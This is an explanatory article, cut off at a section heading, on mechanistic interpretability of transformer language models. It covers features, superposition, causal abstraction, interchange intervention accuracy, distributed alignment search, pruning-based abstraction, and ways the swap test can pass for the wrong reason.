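# Explaining transformer language models through features and abstract causal structure, in order to predict and control them

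## What is to be explained, and what success would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Nearly all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use an architecture called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure but not the algorithm that the trained network runs, and for most of what these networks can do, nobody knows that algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out from the network's internal computations.

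One aim in this field is to find a small causal model that can stand in for the network, at least for a chosen behaviour, and to use it to predict and change what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding in similar terms. People understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. An explanation that reads well but helps with none of these goals does not meet this definition.

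### One prompt through a transformer

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical errors in which a model gets every number right and one sign wrong. In one of their cases the model is expanding the determinant of a 4×4 matrix along its first row and has so far produced this:

det(A) = −3 · det(A₁₁) − (−4) · det(A₁₂)

The next symbol in this expansion should be a plus, because the term for column j has the factor (−1)^(1+j) and the third column comes next. The model wrote a minus, and the error carried through everything after it.

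To produce that symbol, the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of symbols. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which has 4,096 entries in Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" and a "value" vector at each position available to it. The match between the query and each key determines that position's weight, and the weights sum to one. The head takes the weighted average of the values, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. A head could in this way bring forward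 the sign of the previous term, or some information about how many terms the text already contains. The second part, the feed-forward or MLP layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Each entry of the nonlinear function's output is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation.

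Because both parts only ever add, the residual stream at any depth is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in full (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation):

residual stream = token vector + all attention outputs so far + all feed-forward outputs so far

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If two tokens' logits differ by d, the odds between them are e^d to 1, so a lead of 2 logits means odds of about 7 to 1. For the determinant, the relevant lead is that of the minus over the plus. Agarwal and colleagues applied the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to see which sign would have the higher logit if the computation stopped there. Depending on the model,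 between 72% and 97% of the determinant errors they could analyse had their largest lead in the last quarter of the layers. This shows roughly where the wrong sign comes from but does not yet explain why it is wrong.

### Why the weights explain nothing by themselves

Anyone who has a language model's weights can print every number in its computation. But Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a complete mathematical description of the model as one composite function would be useless, on its own, as an explanation of what the network does in a particular context. We could learn the network's output from this description only by running it, and the run would not show which of the billions of operations mattered or what would have happened if one of them had gone differently.

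A single weight has no fixed meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that you can apply any invertible linear transformation to the token vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them, and the model will compute the same function with different numbers.

People often call these networks overparameterised. Strictly, a network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so that many settings of the weights fit equally well and training lands on one of them. The word applies only loosely to language models, which may see far more tokens in training than they have parameters. It matters here because it goes with the hope that any one behaviour depends on far fewer quantities than the network contains. The choice between two signs depends on a single number, the lead, and a short list of facts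 may be enough to determine that number. But some behaviours may have no short description.

### Features, directions and superposition

A shorter description needs units larger than weights, and neurons are the obvious candidates. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. We could label such a neuron "blue". Neurons this easy to label seem to be rare in large language models. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron that was active on both "blue" and legal citations would be an example.

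Researchers therefore speak of features. A feature is a property of the input or the computation, such as "this text is in French" or "the next sign is a minus". The network represents this property, and it can serve as a variable in an explanation. The term has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions and warn against becoming attached to any of them.

The usual hypothesis is that features are directions in a model's activation space rather than individual neurons. In the standard example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. More generally, the hypothesis is that an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature on the current input. One can then measure a feature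 by projecting the activation onto its direction, and change it by adding or subtracting that direction. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list several counterexamples, including features that spread over more than one dimension.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than that, as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed in a toy network how this can work. Their network squeezes a list of feature values x through a narrower layer and tries to recover it:

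x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is the compression matrix, Wᵀ is its transpose, b is a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and inputs on which most features are active at once, the network keeps the two most important features and drops the rest. When each feature is rarely active, it stores more than two. If it spreads five directions evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. A slightly negative b pushes that false signal below zero, and ReLU removes it. The scheme fails only when several features are active together, which is rare. A neuron in such a network helps represent many features, so it looks polysemantic.

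The toy result proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

### Causal models, interventions and ablation

A list of features supplies the terms of an explanation, but the explanation must also specify what depends on what. A causal model does this with a set of variables, each computed from its parents by a stated function. The textbook rule for the determinant is a causal model with three variables in a chain: the column number, the required sign, and the token. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. For example, if the column number is set to 4, whatever the text contains, the causal model gives a minus.

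Interventions are needed because a network may carry information that it never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, a small classifier may be able to read a property from the activations even though no later layer depends on that property. Millière and Buckner use a test from the philosophy of science, under which X is a direct cause of Y only if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. In a network, the experimenter overwrites an activation and lets the remaining layers run. When Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a single "sign direction" from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in a set of calculus problems became plus signs. Subtracting random directions of matched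 size had no such effect. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing a layer's output with zero or with its average.

The textbook rule describes the task correctly, but it doesn't describe the network well because the network makes mistakes and the rule never does. In Qwen-2.5-72B, Agarwal and colleagues found two late feed-forward layers (75 and 78) that push towards a minus whatever the right answer is. A third (77) counteracts them, most strongly when the model writes a plus. Errors occur when the push towards minus isn't counteracted strongly enough. A causal model of this network would need one variable for the default push and another for the correction, and could then predict when the sign will be wrong.

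The aim is to reduce the network, a function with billions of parameters that maps text to logits, to a causal model with a handful of variables, each depending on a few others. An alignment map specifies which part of the activations corresponds to each variable. The causal model should be a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

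### A reduction that worked, for one kind of neuron

Neuroscientists have carried out this sort of reduction on a detailed simulation of a biological neuron. *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* (Bast, Fruengel et al., 2024) studies cells in the part of the rat's cortex that processes signals from the whiskers. Each cell receives thousands of inputs per second through synapses scattered over a large branching tree of dendrites, and either fires a spike or does not. The simulation uses partial differential equations to track ion channels along the tree. The aim was to find which properties of the input determine whether the cell fires just after a single whisker is deflected.

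The researchers sorted the active synapses by how recently they had been active, in steps of 1 millisecond, by their distance from the cell body, in steps of 50 micrometres, and by whether they excite or inhibit the cell. They then searched for the weights on these groups that best separated spikes from silence. The weighted count did well, with a score of 0.949 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Next they looked at the trials it got wrong. Most came a few milliseconds after an earlier spike, when the cell is briefly hard to excite, so they added a penalty for recent firing, and the score rose to 0.990. The finished model fits on one line:

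chance of a spike = g(synapse count weighted by place and time − penalty for a recent spike)

where g is a fixed curve that rises with its input. For the simulated cell on which they developed the method, this formula predicted with 96.7% accuracy whether a spike would follow within 25 milliseconds of the whisker's movement. Across seven simulated cells with different shapes and ion channels, the average was 90.9% and the lowest figure 85.0%. The formula also survived an intervention. Removing the input from one class of cells in the deeper cortex weakened the predicted responses, above all to neighbouring whiskers, as the group had earlier found in the full simulation and in living rats.

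The 97% figure is therefore for a copy of a simulation, for the best of seven cells, and for one condition, passive touch in anaesthetised rats. Bast and colleagues state that their formula cannot account for bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals. They also cite earlier work that needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a single neuron over a wide range of inputs. They deliberately gave up generality to get a formula a person can read. Anyone who explains one behaviour of a language model on one family of prompts makes the same trade-off and should state it.

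### What a finished explanation must do

The literature contains many criteria for explanations. Six of them cover most of what a user of an explanation would want.

1. It matches the network's outputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls this behavioural faithfulness. It is the least demanding of the six, because different machinery can produce the same behaviour. Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026), in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, make that point about neurons, and for this reason they compare many different simulations before they trust a mechanism.

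2. It responds correctly to interventions. If the explanation has a variable for "column number", changing the matching activations should change the output as the explanation says. A related and stricter idea in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* is explanatory faithfulness, which asks that the intermediate values agree as well as the final ones.

3. It holds on inputs that nobody used to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that seems to compute whether two things are the same. If it fails on a new version of the task with shapes and arrows, then the internal variable never stood for sameness in general, at best for sameness within a limited domain.

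4. It leaves little out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test: replace every internal variable that the explanation does not mention with values drawn from a baseline distribution, and see whether the behaviour survives.

5. It is short enough to use. The network itself passes the first four tests perfectly as an explanation of itself, which is why length has to count. This requirement pulls against the one before it. A complete explanation may contain redundant parts, and a minimal one may drop variables that matter only on rare inputs.

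6. It yields changes whose effects its authors stated beforehand, including what the change should leave alone. Agarwal and colleagues come close to a model of how to do this. They fixed their target layers and pass marks before scoring 2,253 new cases, and reported that 23 of 29 checks passed.

The neuron formula is short, and it predicts both the output and the effect of the one intervention described above well. It is not claimed to hold under other conditions. Many explanations of language models pass one or two of these tests, but passing one is weak evidence about the others.

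### Prediction and control without understanding

People can control a model's behaviour while knowing very little about how the model produces it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined a well-known method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a vector to their outputs. The same procedure at 16 random heads did much worse, which seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness is localised in the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then replaced the ready-made vector with an edit optimised for each location. With optimised edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of an edit that could change every head. Of 24 single heads picked at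 random, 5 worked as well alone, and none of the 5 had scored highly with the classifier. The study tested only one behaviour in one small, old model, and used another language model to score the results, but it shows that an edit can work at a place that has no special connection with the behaviour.

It is also possible to forecast a model's output without understanding how the model works. In the integration problems of Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus at the critical position in all 111 cases they collected, including the 36 where a plus was right. Anyone with that tally could predict the next sign, and even the next error, without examining the network's internals. But the tally doesn't show what the model would do on a different kind of problem, or what to change to stop the errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grants that accurate prediction may be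 useful even when scientists cannot explain how a network arrives at it, and holds that prediction is necessary for deep understanding but not sufficient. If forecasts are offered as evidence for an explanation, they should beat forecasts made from such a tally, just as steering offered as evidence should beat the best edit at a random location.

Knowing where a behaviour arises does not guarantee control either. Agarwal and colleagues ran the same intervention on five models and two tasks. All five models settled the sign late, with the partial exception of Gemma-3-27B, but the share of errors that the intervention flipped ranged from 4% to 93%. It had little effect on Phi-4, even though that model's determinant errors were the most consistently late. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the winning sign typically leads by 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to 1, so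 subtracting one direction usually doesn't change which sign wins. An explanation of the mechanism that included the number of contributing layers and the size of the lead, as well as the location, would have given reason to expect this weak effect.

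## Stating a causal model and testing it by swapping activations

One approach is to guess which algorithm the network runs, state the guess as a small causal model, and then search the activations for places that could hold the model's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". It requires an exact definition of what counts as a match between the causal model and the network. To test for a match, researchers repeatedly copy part of the activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the causal model implies.

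### When a causal model abstracts a network

Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces the definition of causal abstraction back to a puzzle about cholesterol. Experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol could both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. The total combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so "raise the total by 20" could mean many different interventions. No causal model with total cholesterol as its variable can be right, whatever its equations. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues worked out when two causal models of the same system are consistent. Beckers and Halpern then defined abstraction, in which each variable of the simpler model summarises a group of variables in the detailed one.

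Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapt this definition to neural networks. Call the network L, for low-level, and the causal model H, for high-level. An alignment map gives each variable of H its own group of neurons, and a function that converts the values of those neurons into a value of the variable. The groups may not overlap, and the map ignores any neuron that belongs to none of them. Write τ for the whole translation from states of the network to states of the causal model. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in H,

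τ(L under intervention i, run on x) = H under intervention τ(i), run on τ(x)

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same state as translating the intervention and then applying it to the causal model. Total cholesterol fails this condition because two interventions on LDL and HDL can translate to the same intervention on total cholesterol but have different outcomes.

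A small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, illustrates what an abstraction discards. Its three hidden neurons have the values ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the neurons are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. We can abstract the network by ignoring the third neuron, merging the first two into one variable, and merging that variable's values into "yes" if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and "no" otherwise. The resulting causal model has only this yes/no variable between input and output, and it outputs x₁ if yes and x₂ if no. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment map can be built by ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values.

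Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation for every intervention, so researchers use an approximate version. They choose a measure of how far apart the two sides are, a distribution over interventions, and a way of combining the results into one number. Beckers and colleagues took the largest distance over all interventions, which gives a worst-case guarantee. The usual score for neural networks is an average, which can be good even when the equation fails completely on a few rare interventions.

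### The swap, in numbers

An interchange intervention (also called activation patching) replaces the values of some neurons with the values they take on another input. Most values an experimenter could write into a neuron would mean nothing in terms of the causal model. When the new value comes from another input, that input and the causal model together determine what it means, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

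An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it always gives the right total, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third:

S = X + Y, output = S + Z

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, and the outputs are 6 and 15. If we run the model on the base but set S to its source value, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input produces by itself.

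The experimenter then performs the same operation on the network. They run the network on the source and record the activations at the place suspected of holding S. Then they run it on the base, replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers finish. An output of 12 is evidence for the hypothesis. The output would instead be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the place held only the first number, 15 if it held the finished total, and 6 if later layers did not use the activations there.

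A single pair proves little, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which network and causal model give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tried)

IIA is the simplest case of the approximate abstraction in the previous section. Each pair counts as right or wrong, and the results are averaged with equal weight. If X, Y and Z run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. A place that the network never uses would still score 6.7%, because the two values of S are equal in that share of pairs and the swap should change nothing. An IIA therefore means little without this baseline, which is often around 50% in tasks with yes/no answers.

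An early paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), measured partial success in another way. The researchers took 1,000 examples from a test of logical inference between sentences, and linked two examples whenever swaps in both directions gave the expected results. They then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. Swaps within such a set always work, so this method, unlike an average success rate, identifies inputs on which the explanation holds.

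### Learning where a variable is stored

The adding example assumed that somebody knew where to look. In a large network the number of neuron groups that might hold S is astronomical, and a variable need not occupy a group of neurons at all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the second problem with only two neurons. Their network computes "p and q", with true coded as 1 and false as 0:

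h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network gives the right answer on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that one internal variable holds p and another holds q. Take "p false, q true" as the base and "both true" as the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's should make the answer true. If we assume the first neuron holds p and swap its value, h₁ goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum, 1.54, is too small to make the answer true. The test fails because the network stores p and q in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees from the neurons. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes true.

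Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. It works like this:

1. Choose a variable of the causal model, a place in the network (for example the residual stream after one layer, at one token), and the number k of coordinates that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw a base and a source input, and use the causal model to calculate what the output should be after the swap. This counterfactual output is the training label.
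3. Run the network on both inputs. Multiply both activation vectors at the chosen place by a rotation matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, undo the rotation, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Measure how far the resulting output probabilities are from the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed throughout.
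5. After many pairs, calculate the IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

If Rₖ stands for the first k rows of R, the third step replaces the base activation h_base with

h_new = h_base + Rₖᵀ(Rₖ h_source − Rₖ h_base)

so that only the part of the activation lying in k learned directions changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method more generally. The alignment map can be any invertible function that sorts the activation into one block of coordinates for each variable, plus a spare block for activity that has no effect on the behaviour. A rotation is a simple function of this kind.

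Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that sees four objects and decides whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. The causal model had one variable for each of the two comparisons. With the best settings DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of ordinary neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. (These are the best of three runs, on training pairs.)

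Their other experiment shows that a match can score perfectly and still have the wrong label. They took BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a place that matched the variable "the first word entails the second", again with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained another rotation inside that place and found that it splits almost without loss (up to 0.98) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. So the network was storing the two words there, not the relation between them as a separate variable. The same check on the network with four objects scored at chance, which indicates that this network does store "these two are equal" without storing which objects they are.

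### A price comparison in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca-7B, which was a general-purpose model rather than one trained for the experiment. The instruction was to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. Alpaca got this right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

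| Causal model | What the swapped variable holds | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds themselves | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

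All four give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so only swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base has bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 and a price of 3.50, so its answer is yes. The source has bounds of 2.00 and 7.00 and a price of 1.00, so its answer is no. If Alpaca stores "above the lower bound" as a yes/no fact, swapping in the source's fact changes the base's answer to no. If Alpaca stores the bounds, the swap makes it compare 3.50 with 2.00 and 7.00, and the answer is still yes.

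Wu and colleagues also removed the need for DAS users to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns that number along with the rotation, using a soft boundary that sharpens during training. The rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million entries. They searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400.

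The two boundary models did about as well as Alpaca's own accuracy allowed, and the other two stayed much nearer their baselines. The alignments also carried over to new conditions. One trained with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. With irrelevant text in front of the instruction, or with "True" and "False" in place of yes and no, the best score for the alignment with both boundaries was 0.83. These results are better evidence than the main scores, because a rotation that only exploited quirks of the training prompts would probably have failed on the changed ones.

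Still, each headline score is the best over several layers, token positions and random starts. The lower-scoring models are about ten points above their floors, and the paper doesn't explain why. The top-scoring model, "Left boundary", is also the least detailed. It is the two-boundary model with one variable left out, so its higher score doesn't make it a rival explanation, and IIA alone cannot rank models that differ in detail. Like the textbook rule for the determinant, all four causal models leave out the network's mistakes, so a model that included them could in principle score higher.

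### What the user has to supply

This method requires a hypothesis about the network's causal structure. Wu and colleagues point out that failing to find an alignment doesn't prove that the network lacks the hypothesized structure, partly because the search may miss variables that the network encodes in a highly nonlinear way, and partly because researchers can only test the causal models they think of. The method worked for addition and price comparison because people know several ways to do both, but nobody has a list of candidate models for most of what a language model does.

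The task must also have clear counterfactuals, because DAS needs a definite right output for every swap, both for training and for scoring. If we replace some of a model's activations while it drafts a letter, no rule determines which letter it should produce. It also helps if the network does the task well, since otherwise there is little consistent behaviour to explain. Wu and colleagues kept the two bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range, so their explanation covers only part of an already simple task.

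The user also has to choose which layers and tokens to search, because DAS searches only within one activation vector or a few. In earlier work, the Stanford group narrowed the choice with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from the activations, and with methods that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the output. When they were free to retrain the network, they could instead pick the location in advance and train the network to respond to swaps there as the causal model requires.

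The hypothesis is the hardest of these to supply, and several later methods try to make do with a partial one or with none.

### Combining hypotheses that are each partly right

Pîslar and colleagues carried out the three-number example on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, which they trained until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They wrote seven causal models. Three have an internal variable that holds a single number (X, Y or Z), three have one that holds the sum of a pair, and the last has one that holds the total. They ran DAS for each causal model at each layer, using 256 dimensions of the residual stream for the variable.

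Up to layer 4, the three numbers were stored separately, so no adding had happened yet. At layer 11, only the total could be found. Between these layers, none of the single-number or pair-sum models fitted well. X + Y scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use X but not Z when it reaches Y. But the network didn't simply hold X + Y on every input at any layer, so the variable S from the textbook version is at best part of what this network does.

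The causal model with the finished total scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet computed the total. This causal model specifies almost nothing about the intermediate steps. It requires only that a swap make the network output the source's total, which happens whenever the swap carries over all the network's information about the source's three numbers.

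To deal with this, Pîslar and colleagues let the causal model change with the input. A combined model might use X + Y as its variable on some inputs, a different variable on others, and no internal variable on the rest, which count as unexplained. The model's faithfulness, measured by IIA, trades off against its strength, the number of inputs it explains. The user sets a level of faithfulness, and the method looks for the combination that explains the most inputs at that level. On the addition task and a Boolean logic task, combined models explained more inputs at every level of faithfulness than the original models alone.

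The approach makes explicit that a causal model can easily get a high IIA if it specifies little, which was only implicit in the Alpaca scores. People still have to guess, because they write the list that the parts come from. A user would also want to know what the inputs in each group have in common. Otherwise, the combined model gives no reason to expect one variable rather than another on a new input.

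### Pruning as a search for abstractions

Engineers prune networks by removing the parts that matter least, which makes the networks smaller and faster. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses pruning to search for causal abstractions without any hypothesis. The method starts with an intervention that fixes one neuron's activation at a constant c for every input. The next layer multiplies that activation by a column of weights w and adds the result to a vector of constants b. Since the activation is fixed, the product is constant too, so we can replace b with b + cw and delete the neuron. The resulting smaller network is also a causal model. Its variables are the remaining neurons, and its alignment map reads off their values.

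The search then comes down to finding the neurons that cost least to replace. Let a be the neuron's activation on one example, and let g and h be the slope and the curvature of the network's loss (its training error) with respect to that activation. Replacing a with c changes the loss by approximately

average over examples of [ g(c − a) + ½h(c − a)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best constant:

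c = (sum of h·a − sum of g) / (sum of h)

If the slopes are zero, as they roughly are in a well-trained network, and the curvature is the same on every example, then the best constant is the neuron's average activation and the cost is proportional to its variance. Ranking neurons by variance is an existing pruning method, and the derivation shows which assumptions it depends on. If we instead measure the damage by the squared change in the logits, and the logits depend linearly on the neuron, the cost becomes

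cost = variance of the activation × squared length of w

The extra factor matters because the scale of a neuron is arbitrary. We can double a ReLU neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes. This multiplies the variance by four but leaves the product unchanged. Asiaee used each rule to select half of the neurons in a small image classifier, before and after randomly rescaling them. The product rule always gave the same set. The variance rule's two sets had an overlap of 0.35, compared with about 0.33 expected for two random sets.

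Asiaee also proves a link between the logit cost and IIA. A swap can make the reduced model and the network disagree only if the difference between their logits is large enough to overturn the leading answer. If the leading answer is always ahead by at least γ logits after a swap, and D is the average squared difference between the two sets of logits, then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

With a lead of 4 logits and D = 0.4, at least 90% of swaps must agree. The guarantee is weaker if some answers are nearly tied.

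The measured results are modest. In the small image classifier, which has 256 neurons in its last hidden layer, keeping three-quarters, half and a quarter of them gave IIAs of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.48, compared with 0.72, 0.54 and 0.38 for neurons chosen at random. Without rescaling, the variance rule was within 0.03 of the product rule at all three sizes. In a larger classifier with 100 categories, keeping half the neurons gave an IIA of only 0.37. The method did better on a toy network that computes a short logical formula, where keeping half the neurons gave 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a random half. In a vision transformer that Asiaee retrained after pruning, random pruning recovered accuracy as well as any other method, so accuracy after retraining does not show which neurons make a good causal model.

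None of these experiments used a language model. More importantly for explanation, pruning produces a shorter list of neurons, not a variable such as "the sum of the first two numbers", so a person would still have to work out what the 128 remaining neurons stand for. The fixed alignment map does, however, make it hard for researchers to fool themselves, whereas a sufficiently flexible learned map can score highly even on an untrained network.

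*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) aims to find new variables, as well as select existing ones, without a hypothesis. Its motivating example is a network that predicts how proteins fold, for which no one could list the candidate algorithms. The method assumes that many neurons do similar jobs, so a few hidden factors can account for how the neurons affect one another (a "low-rank" structure). The paper proves that, under this assumption, an existing causal discovery algorithm recovers a causal model over those factors, and that this model is a causal abstraction of the network. The researchers checked the theory on simulated systems with known answers. They also applied the method to a network that does arithmetic, but judged those learned abstractions only qualitatively.

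## How the swap test can pass for the wrong reason

A causal model can reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) near 100% even if the network doesn't compute the model's variables. The high score can come instead from the alignment map, or from a pathway that the network doesn't use on normal inputs. Researchers have documented several ways this happens, and they disagree about how much some of them matter.

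### An alignment map that does the computing

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) normally learns a rotation, which can only find variables that the network stores along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require variables to be stored this way, and some features may not be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Finding such features is a reason to allow a more flexible map than a rotation.

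Sutter and colleagues prove that the test becomes empty if the map may be any invertible function. Any causal model that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
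3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very demanding for a language model. The paper proves that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps, which are the interventions used to compute IIA.

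The proof builds the map layer by layer, and the three-number adder shows the idea. Suppose the network first computes X + Y, but somebody claims that it first computes Y + Z. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source. After a swap, the true account implies an output of 9 + 3 = 12, and the false one implies 1 + 14 = 15. Since the source's activation determines the source's input, some function computes 14 from that activation, even if the network never adds 5 and 9. The map does this addition itself, puts the result in one coordinate, and keeps the information about the base in the others. After the swap, the coordinates contain 14 and (1, 2, 3), which determine the output of 15 that the false account implies. The inverse of the map then converts these coordinates into an activation from which the remaining layers output 15. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation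 exists.

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The causal model has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The alignment map was a reversible neural network. Only the versions of Pythia with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, yet the causal model aligned with all sizes, and perfectly with models whose weights were still random. The largest version starts to solve the task around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map its IIA was near-perfect at every stage, including before any training.

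A trained map can still fail the swap test. A map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with other names, so it had not captured anything general about the order of names. In a second task, where a small network compares four objects, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network. But IIA stayed near 50% with every map for a causal model that copies the first object, probably because the maps were too small. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it.

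The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed. But the user must then assume something about how the network stores information, and the test can't check that assumption, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. In the names task, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy. This makes the linear assumption look reasonable there, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The researchers advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is some reason to expect linear features.

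### Several explanations of one small network

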